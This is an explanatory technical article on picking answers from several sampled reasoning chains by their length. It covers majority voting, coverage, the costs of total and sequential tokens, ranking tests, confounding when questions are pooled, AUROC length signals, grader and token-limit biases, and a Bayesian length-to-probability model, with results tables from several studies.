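# Preferring shorter sampled reasoning chains over longer ones

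## Reasoning chains, repeated sampling and what each costs

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. If asked the same question ten times, it will usually produce ten different workings, some several times as long as others, and the answers will not always agree. Several rules for choosing which answer to return favor the shorter workings. One rule starts several attempts at once and takes the first to finish. Others take a vote among the shortest few, or give shorter attempts more weight. All of them are based on a 2025 finding that, in many reasoning models, shorter attempts at a question are more often correct. The rules need no extra training and can save a good deal of computation. They also conflict with what most researchers believed at the time about the value of longer thinking.

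### Tokens, chains and temperature

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. A model writes by computing a probability for every token that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a limit set by the user. The text it writes while working towards an answer is its reasoning chain, and the chain's length is the number of tokens in it. Researchers differ slightly on where a chain ends. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, counted only the tokens between the markers that open and close the model's thinking. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *First Finish Search*, also counted the final answer, reasoning that it is usually too short to change which chain is shortest.

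The variety comes from the picking step. A model that always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, will in principle write the same chain every time. Sampling draws the next token at random instead, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the likely candidates. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of drawing it is

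$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. If there are only two candidate tokens, at 90% and 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.7 shifts them to about 96% and 4%. As *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Over thousands of tokens, even those with a 4% chance are drawn fairly often, and each unlikely draw changes the text on which all later draws depend. On a geometry problem, one chain might set up coordinates while another looks for similar triangles, and by the thousandth token the two may have little in common.

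Most experiments on chain length use similar settings. Agarwal and colleagues sampled four chains per question at a temperature of 0.6, while Hassid and colleagues sampled twenty at 0.7. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, sampled five at 0.7 and found that the longest was on average about twice as long as the shortest. A sample of twenty tends to include shorter and longer chains than a sample of five. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, Hassid and colleagues measured an average of 4,562 tokens for the shortest chain on a set of competition problems, 9,614 for a randomly chosen one and 17,689 for the longest. Because the model and questions were the same, the nearly fourfold difference between shortest and longest came from chance in the sampling.

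### Choosing an answer from several chains

Once several chains exist, some rule has to settle on one answer. The usual one is the majority vote, which returns the answer that most of the chains reach. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it for reasoning chains. If *m* chains end in the answers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*, the vote returns

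$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if chain *i* ends in answer *a* and 0 otherwise. Every chain counts once, whatever its length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote among 40 sampled chains.

In majority voting, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where voting still selects the correct answer if the wrong ones are scattered over many values. But if 30% of chains are right and 40% make the same mistake, drawing more chains only makes the wrong result more certain. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Numbers are easy to match, but there is no obvious way to tally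 essays or proofs, and Wang and colleagues confined their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

Coverage is the more lenient measure. It is the share of questions for which at least one sampled chain is correct, and many papers write it as pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of chains. Researchers normally estimate it from a larger pool. If a model has produced *N* chains for a question and *C* of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes a correct one is

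$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and coverage is the average of this over all questions. With 20 chains, 5 of them correct, a single chain succeeds 25% of the time, and a set of four contains a correct chain about 72% of the time. Coverage is therefore a ceiling: no rule that picks one of the sampled answers can beat it.

Accuracy can fall far below that ceiling. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 chains per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 chains, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The common ways of choosing an answer, majority voting and scoring by a separate model, barely improved in accuracy, with the largest gain being from 40.50% to 41.41%. The samples nearly always included a correct answer, but the selection rule missed it more often than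 not. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses. Coverage is a poor guide on multiple-choice questions for this reason, since ten blind guesses at a four-option question include the right option 94% of the time.

Still, the gap leaves room for a better way of choosing. Length is an attractive signal to try because a program can count tokens without interpreting the text or using a second model to judge it.

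### Total tokens and sequential tokens

Agarwal and colleagues measure the resources a rule uses in two ways. Total tokens, which track the amount of computation, are all the tokens the model generates across all chains for a question, including chains that the rule cuts off. Sequential tokens, which track the waiting time, are those the model must generate one after another before an answer is ready.

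For example, four chains of 5,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens use 45,000 total tokens. If they run in parallel and a majority vote needs all four answers, the user waits for the longest chain, so the sequential token count is 20,000. At 50 tokens a second, that takes 400 seconds, with only one chain running for the last 160. On hardware that can run only one chain at a time, the sequential count would rise to 45,000.

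With R1-Distill-Qwen, Agarwal and colleagues found that a single chain took 11,400 tokens on average over their four test sets. A majority vote among four chains took 45,800 tokens in total, about four times as many. Although the chains ran in parallel, the wait grew by more than a third, to 15,700 sequential tokens, because the vote needs all four chains to finish and the longest of four tends to be longer than one drawn at random.

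Token count only approximates computation. In the formula that Brown and colleagues use, the computation for each token has a fixed part, proportional to the number of parameters in the model, and a part that grows with the amount of text already written. By this formula, in a model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and an internal width of 5,120, the 20,000th token takes about 40% more computation than the first. One chain of 20,000 tokens therefore takes somewhat more computation than four of 5,000. Parallel chains can also share the processing of the question, and they use hardware more efficiently when they run as a batch. Comparing methods at equal token totals therefore tends to favor the long chain slightly.

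The two ways of using more tokens on a question also differ on these two measures. Sequential lengthening puts the extra tokens into one chain, by letting the model continue or forcing it to. The best-known technique is budget forcing, which replaces the model's end-of-thinking signal with a word such as "Wait" and has uneven effects on accuracy. Parallel sampling puts the extra tokens into more chains and then chooses among their answers. Suppose a user who has been paying for one chain of 10,000 tokens is willing to pay for 40,000. Lengthening the chain to 40,000 tokens makes the wait four times as long. Four parallel chains cost about the same in total, but the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes.

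### The tests

Three sets of questions recur in this research. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a US contest for strong high-school students. Each year it has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a harder student competition whose February round supplies another 30 problems. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) put the top 1% of human entrants at 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT.

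GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The questions come from a larger set of 448. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65% on that larger set. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, after spending an average of more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. The Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

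Leading models have now largely solved all three tests. The top score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard was 98.13% in April 2026, and the top score on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45% in September; the company no longer runs either test on new models. Balunovic and colleagues recorded 92.5% on HMMT in 2025. The tests remain useful for comparing selection rules on the models of early 2025, which got enough questions wrong for one rule to beat another. Hassid and colleagues found that a single random chain from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right on 71.8% of the 2024 AIME problems and 38.3% of the HMMT problems. Testing the same rules on a current model will require harder questions, because a model that is right 98% of the time has almost no wrong answers for a rule to correct.

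The mathematics sets have two weaknesses that matter for judging claims. The first is that they are small. On a set of 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a rule that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 8 points, against about 3 on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Comparing two rules on the same sampled chains removes some of that noise, but not all. The second weakness is leakage. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that the 2024 AIME problems had entered the training data of leading models. A model that has partly memorized a solution might well reach it quickly, which would make short chains look better than they are. Results on problems newer than the model therefore deserve more weight.

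### Why researchers trusted longer chains

The first well-known rule for choosing chains by length favored longer ones. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, sampled 50 chains per question and took a vote only among those with the most steps, counting each line of text as a step. They worried that a model can jump to an answer based on a superficial pattern in its training data, and a chain with many steps seemed less likely to have done so. The best results came from keeping the 30 to 40 chains with the most steps. In their tests, voting among the chains with the fewest steps was always less accurate than voting among all 50.

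The gains were modest. With GPT-3, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.5% under an ordinary vote to 72.6%, and with Codex, a related model, from 82.6% to 82.9%. But the comparison was fair. It was between chains that one model had written for the same question, so the result can't be explained by hard questions needing more work. The clash with later findings more likely comes from the kind of model used. Neither GPT-3 nor Codex had the training that makes a reasoning model check and revise its own work at length. They imitated worked examples in the prompt, and even the examples that Fu and colleagues chose for their many steps averaged nine lines. A chain that short, unlike one of 10,000 tokens, has little text to spare, so a missing line may well be a missing piece of the argument.

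Reasoning models then gave much stronger support to the belief that longer reasoning helps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the o1 model in September 2024, with a graph showing that its AIME accuracy rose steadily as it used more computation for thinking. With one chain per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. A majority vote among 64 chains raised o1's score to 83%, but on GPQA Diamond the same vote added less than a point. The s1 model, released in January 2025, was trained on only 1,000 questions with reasoning chains from a Google model. Its developers used budget forcing to control how long it thought, and reported that it performed better with more thinking. DeepSeek had meanwhile observed that R1's chains grew longer during training while its results on hard tasks improved. In the spring of 2025, Hassid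 and colleagues described the link between longer thinking and better answers as common wisdom.

None of the later results compared chains as Fu and colleagues had. The OpenAI and s1 experiments gave a model more or less room to think and measured its average score, while DeepSeek followed a model through training. These results are good evidence that a model needs room to think, especially on hard problems, but weak evidence about how to choose between two finished chains for the same problem, one of 6,000 tokens and one of 18,000. The longer chain may be longer because the model checked its work carefully, or because it made a mistake early and spent 12,000 tokens trying to recover. A model could easily do better on average with a larger allowance and still do worst on the attempts that use most of it. The results therefore leave open how length relates to correctness among several chains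 for one question, and how someone who has to pick an answer should use it.

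## How to test whether a model's shorter chains are more often correct

Anyone with an answer key and several sampled chains per question can check whether a model's shorter chains are more often correct. The check must compare short and long chains that the same model produced for the same question. Pooling chains across questions mixes the effect of length with that of difficulty, which can make short chains look more accurate even when they have no advantage within each question.

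### Ranking the chains by length

The basic test has three steps. Sample *n* chains for every question, using the temperature and token limit of the intended application. Grade each final answer, and sort the chains for each question from shortest to longest. Then, for each rank *r*, compute the share of questions whose *r*-th shortest chain is correct:

$$A_r = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} y_{q,(r)}$$

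Here *Q* is the set of questions, and *y*<sub>*q*,(*r*)</sub> is 1 if the *r*-th shortest chain for question *q* is correct and 0 otherwise. If length is unrelated to correctness within a question, all *n* accuracies should be close to that of a randomly chosen chain. If shorter chains are more often correct, accuracy falls as the rank rises. Differences in difficulty between questions can't cause this drop, because every question contributes exactly one chain to every rank.

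The result depends on *n*, so a test with 20 chains doesn't directly measure a rule that will draw only four. There is no need to sample again, though. If a question has *n* chains, the chance that the *i*-th shortest is also the shortest in a random selection of *k* is

$$\binom{n-i}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A weighted average of correctness over 20 chains can estimate how often the shortest of four would be right. The shortest chain gets a weight of 20%, the next 17%, the third 14%, and so on. Hassid and colleagues used an estimate of this kind to evaluate their own rule. It is less noisy than the accuracy at rank 1, which uses just one chain per question.

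Another test compares the average lengths of right and wrong chains on questions for which the model produced at least one of each. You compute the two averages for each question, then average each of them over the questions. This leaves out questions the model always or never gets right, but the choice of chain makes no difference to those. Because averages in tokens give more weight to questions with long chains, it is also worth computing the ratio of wrong to right length for each question.

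The two tests can give different impressions. Suppose a model writes ten chains for a question. Eight are about 8,000 tokens long, four of them right and four wrong, and the other two are wrong and 30,000 tokens long. The right chains average about 8,000 tokens and the wrong ones about 15,300, nearly twice as many. But among the eight shorter chains, length is unrelated to correctness. The shortest chain is right half the time, against 40% for a chain drawn at random, and the whole gain comes from avoiding the two longest chains. A gap in average length is therefore weaker evidence for taking the shortest chain than the ranking test is.

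### Shortest, random and longest

Hassid and colleagues ran the fullest published ranking test. They drew 20 chains per question from four open reasoning models, using questions from GPQA Diamond and three sets of 30 mathematics problems. LN-Super-49B is Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter reasoning version of Meta's Llama 3.3, R1-32B is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, QwQ-32B comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, and R1-670B is the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's full R1 model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when taking the shortest, a random or the longest chain for each question. The last column gives the average chain length on the mathematics sets.

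| Model | Chain | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | Maths average | Tokens (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | shortest | 69.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 63.4 | 7,083 |
| | random | 65.1 | 58.8 | 51.3 | 33.0 | 47.7 | 12,270 |
| | longest | 57.6 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 28.9 | 19,098 |
| R1-32B | shortest | 64.7 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 5,791 |
| | random | 62.5 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 38.3 | 55.5 | 11,218 |
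| | longest | 57.1 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 23.3 | 37.8 | 19,233 |
| QwQ-32B | shortest | 64.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 10,109 |
| | random | 63.7 | 82.0 | 72.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 14,685 |
| | longest | 54.5 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 21,867 |
| R1-670B | shortest | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 12,750 |
| | random | 76.2 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 18,954 |
| | longest | 63.1 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 58.9 | 24,615 |

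LN-Super-49B is the clearest case. On the mathematics sets, its shortest chains were correct 63.4% of the time, random ones 47.7%, and the longest 28.9%. For R1-670B on HMMT, the shortest chain was correct on 25 of the 30 problems and the longest on 12.

Choosing the shortest chain doesn't always beat choosing one at random. It lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 72.3% to 66.7% and R1-32B's on HMMT from 38.3% to 36.7%. R1-670B lost about half a point on both AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. These losses are small, the largest being less than two problems out of 30, but several of the gains are no larger.

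The longest chain, by contrast, did worse than a random one in all 16 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. On GPQA Diamond, choosing the longest chain lowered accuracy by 5 to 13 points, while choosing the shortest raised it by at most 4. The table is stronger evidence for avoiding a model's longest chains than for choosing its very shortest. For some models the two approaches may give nearly the same results, since choosing the shortest chain also avoids the extremely long ones.

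Smaller models followed the pattern more closely. Hassid and colleagues repeated the test on Nvidia's LN-Nano-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill-Qwen. For both models, the shortest chain was correct more often than a random one on all four question sets. With the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy in mathematics was 57.8% for the shortest chain, 41.7% for a random one and 22.2% for the longest.

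Zeng and colleagues had run a similar test with five chains per question. They tested an early version of QwQ, R1, three smaller models trained on R1's output, and LIMO, a model trained on a small set of worked solutions. Besides GPQA Diamond, they used 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, 500 problems from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, and MATH-500, an easier set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy varied much less from rank to rank than length did. It didn't rise consistently with length for any model and sometimes fell, especially on AIME and Omni-MATH.

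Zeng and colleagues also compared right and wrong chains for the same questions. The right chains were shorter on average for every model and every dataset, and the gap was widest for the weaker models. Consistent gaps in average length alongside modest differences between ranks would fit with a few very long chains causing much of the effect. The smaller sample probably also narrows the differences between ranks, because the longest of five chains is less extreme than the longest of 20.

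*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy peaked at a middle length, whereas Hassid and colleagues had found that it fell as chains got longer. The newer study tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, and measured each chain's length in standard deviations from the average length of correct chains for the same question. The peak appeared on questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Accuracy on these was highest at or slightly below the average length, and lower for chains that were much shorter or much longer. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions.

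Some of this hump may be an artifact of measuring length from the average of the correct chains. When a question has only two or three correct chains, their lengths lie close to their own average, while the wrong chains can be any length, so accuracy will seem to peak in the middle even if length is unrelated to correctness. Measuring from the average of all the chains for a question would avoid the problem. Still, the finding is a good reason to plot accuracy at every length rank. If accuracy peaks at the third or fourth shortest of 20 chains, a vote among several short chains is likely to do better than the shortest chain alone.

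### Why pooling questions misleads

Many reports that short chains are better rest on pooled comparisons, and a small example shows how these go wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 chains for an easy question and 100 for a hard one. On the easy question its chains take about 5,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. On the hard one they take about 15,000 tokens and are right 20% of the time. Within each question, length is unrelated to correctness, so taking the shortest chain gains nothing. Now pool all 200 chains. The average length of the correct ones is

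$$\frac{90 \times 5{,}000 + 20 \times 15{,}000}{110} \approx 6{,}800 \text{ tokens}$$

and that of the wrong ones is

$$\frac{10 \times 5{,}000 + 80 \times 15{,}000}{90} \approx 13{,}900 \text{ tokens}$$

The wrong chains are twice as long on average, purely because most of them come from the hard question.

*Mat-Pref* (2026), which tested a model on questions about inorganic materials, reports that wrong chains were slightly longer than correct ones (1,764 characters against 1,712), but adds that the correct chains may be shorter because the questions were easier. Pooling chains from several models can also distort the comparison. *U-Space* (2026) pooled chains from three models and found that the median wrong chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. The models had different typical lengths, which alone produced a second peak in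 the length distribution for one benchmark. If the model with the longest chains was also the least accurate, that would explain some of the difference in length between wrong and correct chains.

Pooling can also hide an effect. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed 4,091 attempts by people to solve 400 visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than failed ones. But people also spent longer on puzzles that fewer of them solved. In the pooled data the two effects nearly canceled, so successful and failed attempts seemed to take almost the same time.

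Wang found the opposite for reasoning models on the same puzzles, with failed chains longer than successful ones. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison held the puzzle fixed but not the model, and the result could partly reflect weaker models writing longer chains. A test for choosing among one model's chains has to compare chains from the same model on the same question.

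With enough chains, you can see both effects in the same data. Hassid and colleagues sorted their mathematics problems into three equal groups by how often the model solved them, then compared right and wrong chains within each group. The figures are average lengths in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Easy: right / wrong | Medium: right / wrong | Hard: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 5.3 / 11.1 | 11.4 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 16.8 |
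| R1-32B | 4.9 / 13.7 | 10.9 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 15.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 / none wrong | 14.8 / 21.6 | 19.1 / 22.8 |
| R1-670B | 13.0 / none wrong | 15.3 / 20.9 | 23.0 / 31.7 |

Harder problems took up to about three times as many tokens as easy ones. Yet in every group with both correct and incorrect chains, the correct ones were shorter, except on the hardest GPQA questions, where the difference disappeared or slightly reversed. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with the older belief in longer thinking, because a model can need long chains to solve hard problems and still do better with its shorter attempts at any one of them.

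No fixed length separates right chains from wrong ones. For LN-Super-49B, the average right chain on a hard problem (12,400 tokens) was longer than the average wrong chain on an easy one (11,100). Discarding every chain above 12,000 tokens would therefore tend to remove right chains on hard problems while keeping wrong chains on easy ones.

Splitting by difficulty only partly solves the pooling problem. Each group still contains 30 problems of varying difficulty, and most of the correct chains in the hard group probably come from its easiest problems. That could explain a gap as small as R1-32B's 14,400 tokens against 15,800. The ranking test doesn't have this weakness, so it should carry more weight.

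### Length as a confidence signal

Researchers also use chain length for a related purpose, which is to judge how far to trust a single answer. They usually report the result as an AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For chain length, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a shorter chain than a randomly chosen wrong one. With *N*<sub>+</sub> correct answers and *N*<sub>−</sub> wrong ones, and *L* for chain length, it is

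$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-} \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \; \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[L_i < L_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[L_i = L_j] \right)$$

If the correct chains have 4,000 and 9,000 tokens and the wrong ones 7,000 and 12,000, the correct chain is shorter in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means every correct chain is shorter than every wrong one, and 0.5 means length predicts correctness no better than chance. Below 0.5, the correct chain in a pair is more often the longer one.

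Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* for four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all built on Qwen2.5. They used about 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly multiple-choice or short-answer, on medicine, science and general knowledge. Averaged over the datasets, length scored between 0.65 and 0.76 for the larger reasoning models, depending on the model and the prompt. For the Qwen2.5 model without reasoning training, length scored between 0.57 and 0.63.

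Length predicted correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence, and the sum of the two usually did better than either alone. Scores varied a good deal between datasets. With one prompt, OpenThinker2-32B scored 0.84 on trivia questions but only 0.58 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Devic and colleagues concluded that length is informative because of reasoning training.

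Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that conclusion. Althoubi drew eight chains for each of 1,171 questions from eight models, counting Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice because each can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Reasoning made no visible difference on MATH-500, where the average was 0.872 with it and 0.878 without. The highest score on MATH-500, 0.929, came from Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training.

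Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the questions. On competition mathematics, chain length ranges widely and tracks difficulty, while on the knowledge questions that Devic and colleagues used it varies much less. Lucky guesses also hold multiple-choice scores down. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, nothing in its output can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Suppose it has accuracy *a* on questions where blind guessing succeeds with probability *c*. It then knows a share *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the answers, and no signal can score above

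$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its usable answers on GPQA Diamond right. By this estimate, more than half of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling was 0.735. The ceiling for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on was 0.902. Guessing therefore explains only part of the low multiple-choice scores, at least for the stronger models.

Length also transferred poorly from one benchmark to another. For all eight models, its score was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500. Among the four signals Althoubi compared, length had the largest drop for six models and practically tied for the largest for the other two. Some of the drop is probably because typical chain length differs between benchmarks. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME and 4,900 on the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro,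 so in a combined ranking, a wrong MMLU-Pro answer will often have a shorter chain than a right AIME answer. *SELFDOUBT*, a paper that proposes another signal, also describes length as inconsistent across models.

Both sets of scores are computed on chains pooled across questions. Devic and colleagues used one chain per question, so every pair they compared came from two different questions. Althoubi had eight chains per question but scored them across whole benchmarks, so nearly all of those pairs also came from different questions. A wrong chain can be paired with at most seven correct chains for its own question, but with hundreds or thousands for other questions. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, same-question pairs make up at most about 1% of the total on AMC, the smallest benchmark, with 83 problems.

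A high score of this kind is very little help in deciding which of several chains to choose. In the example with one easy and one hard question, length would have an AUROC of about 0.85 if all the chains for the easy question were shorter than all those for the hard one. That matches or exceeds many published scores, even though length did not predict correctness within either question.

Devic and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation. They took 10,000 mathematics questions that another language model had rated for difficulty, and found that length still predicted correctness better than chance among questions with the same rating. This makes it less likely that difficulty explains everything. But two questions with the same rating can differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular model, and a single chain for each isn't enough to tell whether they do.

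Pooled scores can help decide which answers to check again, perhaps with a person or a stronger model, because an unusually long chain suggests that the question is hard for the model. The relevant measure for choosing among chains is an AUROC that counts only pairs from the same question, averaged over the questions that have both right and wrong chains. A model could score 0.95 on the pooled measure and 0.5 on this one. Such a gap may help explain why Althoubi found no benefit from weighting votes by length or other confidence signals, even though length had looked very informative.

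### Cut-off chains, graders and sampling error

Even a within-question comparison can mislead, perhaps most often because some chains reach the token limit. Such a chain is among the longest for its question and usually has no final answer, so a grader marks it wrong. The limit alone can therefore make longer chains seem less accurate. Althoubi found that Qwen3-8B with reasoning on reached a 32,768-token limit in only 0.55% of chains on MATH-500, but in 9.2% (66 of 720) on AIME. If those 66 chains each came from a different problem, they would be the longest chains for 66 of the 90 AIME problems.

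Hassid and colleagues used the same limit and left unfinished chains out of this comparison, saying that many were stuck in endless loops. The limit therefore doesn't explain the poor results of their longest chains. Leaving out unfinished chains could still bias the comparison, since some might have reached the right answer with a higher limit. But it also removes failures from the random baseline, which makes that baseline harder for the shortest chain to beat.

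Zeng and colleagues checked the effect of the token limit by varying it on AIME. Limits below about 16,000 tokens clearly lowered accuracy, and raising the limit further helped little, so they judged that their own limit of about 32,000 was not the main cause of their results. Devic and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens, which is very tight for a reasoning model. It is best to raise the limit until few chains reach it and to report the share that still do for each dataset. Giving the results with and without those chains also helps. Results that count unfinished chains as wrong show what a user with that limit would get, but they should not be treated as evidence that long reasoning is worse.

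Graders can introduce a similar bias. A program that looks for a final answer may miss one that follows long, untidy text or has an unexpected form. In Althoubi's data, Gemma-3-12B sometimes answered multiple-choice questions with a computed value instead of an option's letter, and the grader marked all of these answers wrong. They made up about 5% of the model's answers on MMLU-Pro and 7% on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro they were longer than the rest, with a correlation of 0.475 between length and failure to match an option.

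Graders that score how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text are even worse, because the score depends on length. Comparing only the final number or letter avoids this problem. Zeng and colleagues ran two grading programs and accepted an answer if either one did, which reduces the number of correct answers marked wrong. With any grader, it is worth reading a few dozen of the longest chains it marked wrong.

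With 30 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Sampling 20 chains per question doesn't give 600 independent observations, because chains for the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Resampling whole questions with all their chains, as Althoubi did, gives error bars that account for this.

Comparing the shortest chain with a random one on the same questions is more precise, because only questions with both right and wrong chains add noise. Suppose the model always solves 12 of 30 questions, never solves 6, and solves the other 12 half the time. Its accuracy is 60%, but if length is irrelevant, the accuracy gap between the shortest and the average chain has a standard error of only about 6 points. One can test an observed gap by shuffling the lengths among each question's chains a few thousand times and recomputing the gap after each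 shuffle. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce such a gap. With the same mix of questions, detecting a true gain of 5 points with any confidence would take about 160 questions, more than five times the size of an HMMT set.

The same reasoning gives a standard error of roughly 3 points for the 90 mathematics problems in the table from Hassid and colleagues. LN-Super-49B's gain of 15.7 points from taking the shortest chain is far larger than that, while QwQ-32B's gain of 2.2 points is smaller than one standard error. The gains for R1-32B (4.5 points) and R1-670B (5.1 points) fall in between. Taking the longest chain loses 12 to 19 points, which is too much to attribute to chance for any of the four models.

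## Why the shorter chain tends to be the correct one

When a model's correct chains tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, a chain's length is evidence of whether it is correct, and Bayes' rule turns that evidence into a probability. It is harder to explain why wrong chains run longer, though researchers have suggested false starts, uncertainty and a side effect of training. The explanation matters in practice because forcing a model to write a short chain can have the opposite effect from selecting a short chain among its samples.

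### From length to probability

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the lengths of correct chains follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ*<sub>1</sub> and standard deviation *σ*<sub>1</sub>. Wrong chains follow another, with mean *μ*<sub>2</sub> and standard deviation *σ*<sub>2</sub>. Write *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) for the heights of the two curves at length *x*, and *α* for the share of all chains that are correct. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a chain of length *x* is correct:

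$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha f_1(x)}{\alpha f_1(x) + (1-\alpha) f_2(x)}$$

Let *z*<sub>1</sub> = (*x* − *μ*<sub>1</sub>)/*σ*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> = (*x* − *μ*<sub>2</sub>)/*σ*<sub>2</sub> be the distances of *x* from the two means, counted in standard deviations. Substituting the equation of the normal curve and dividing top and bottom by the numerator leaves

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_1}{\alpha\,\sigma_2}\, e^{(z_1^2 - z_2^2)/2}}$$

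For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the AIME problems, correct chains averaged 7,200 tokens with a standard deviation of 4,800, and wrong chains averaged 15,400 with a standard deviation of 6,000. Agarwal and colleagues set *α* to one half. A chain of 7,800 tokens is 0.125 standard deviations above the mean for correct chains and 1.27 below the mean for wrong ones, so the exponential term is *e* to the power (0.016 − 1.604)/2, or about 0.452. Multiplying by 4.8/6.0 gives 0.361, so the probability that the chain is correct is 1/1.361, or about 73%. The same calculation gives 50% at about 11,600 tokens and 25% at 15,000.

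The paper reports 92% for this model, but that is the value at a length of zero, and no chain is that short. (The fitted curve puts about 7% of correct chains below zero, so the approximation is rough.) With four chains per question, the first to finish averaged 7,800 tokens, so 73% is more realistic. The table repeats the calculation for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-V3, the only other models for which the paper gives these means and spreads. DeepSeek-V3 has had no reasoning training. Lengths are in thousands of tokens.

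| Model | Correct: mean (spread) | Wrong: mean (spread) | Probability at length zero | Average length of first to finish | Probability at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7.2 (4.8) | 15.4 (6.0) | 92% | 7.8 | 73% |
| QwQ-32B | 10.7 (5.7) | 21.3 (6.7) | 97% | 11.8 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.2 (1.6) | 4.5 (3.2) | 66% | 1.4 | 74% |

At length zero, the formula seems to separate the reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3. At realistic lengths, the difference disappears.

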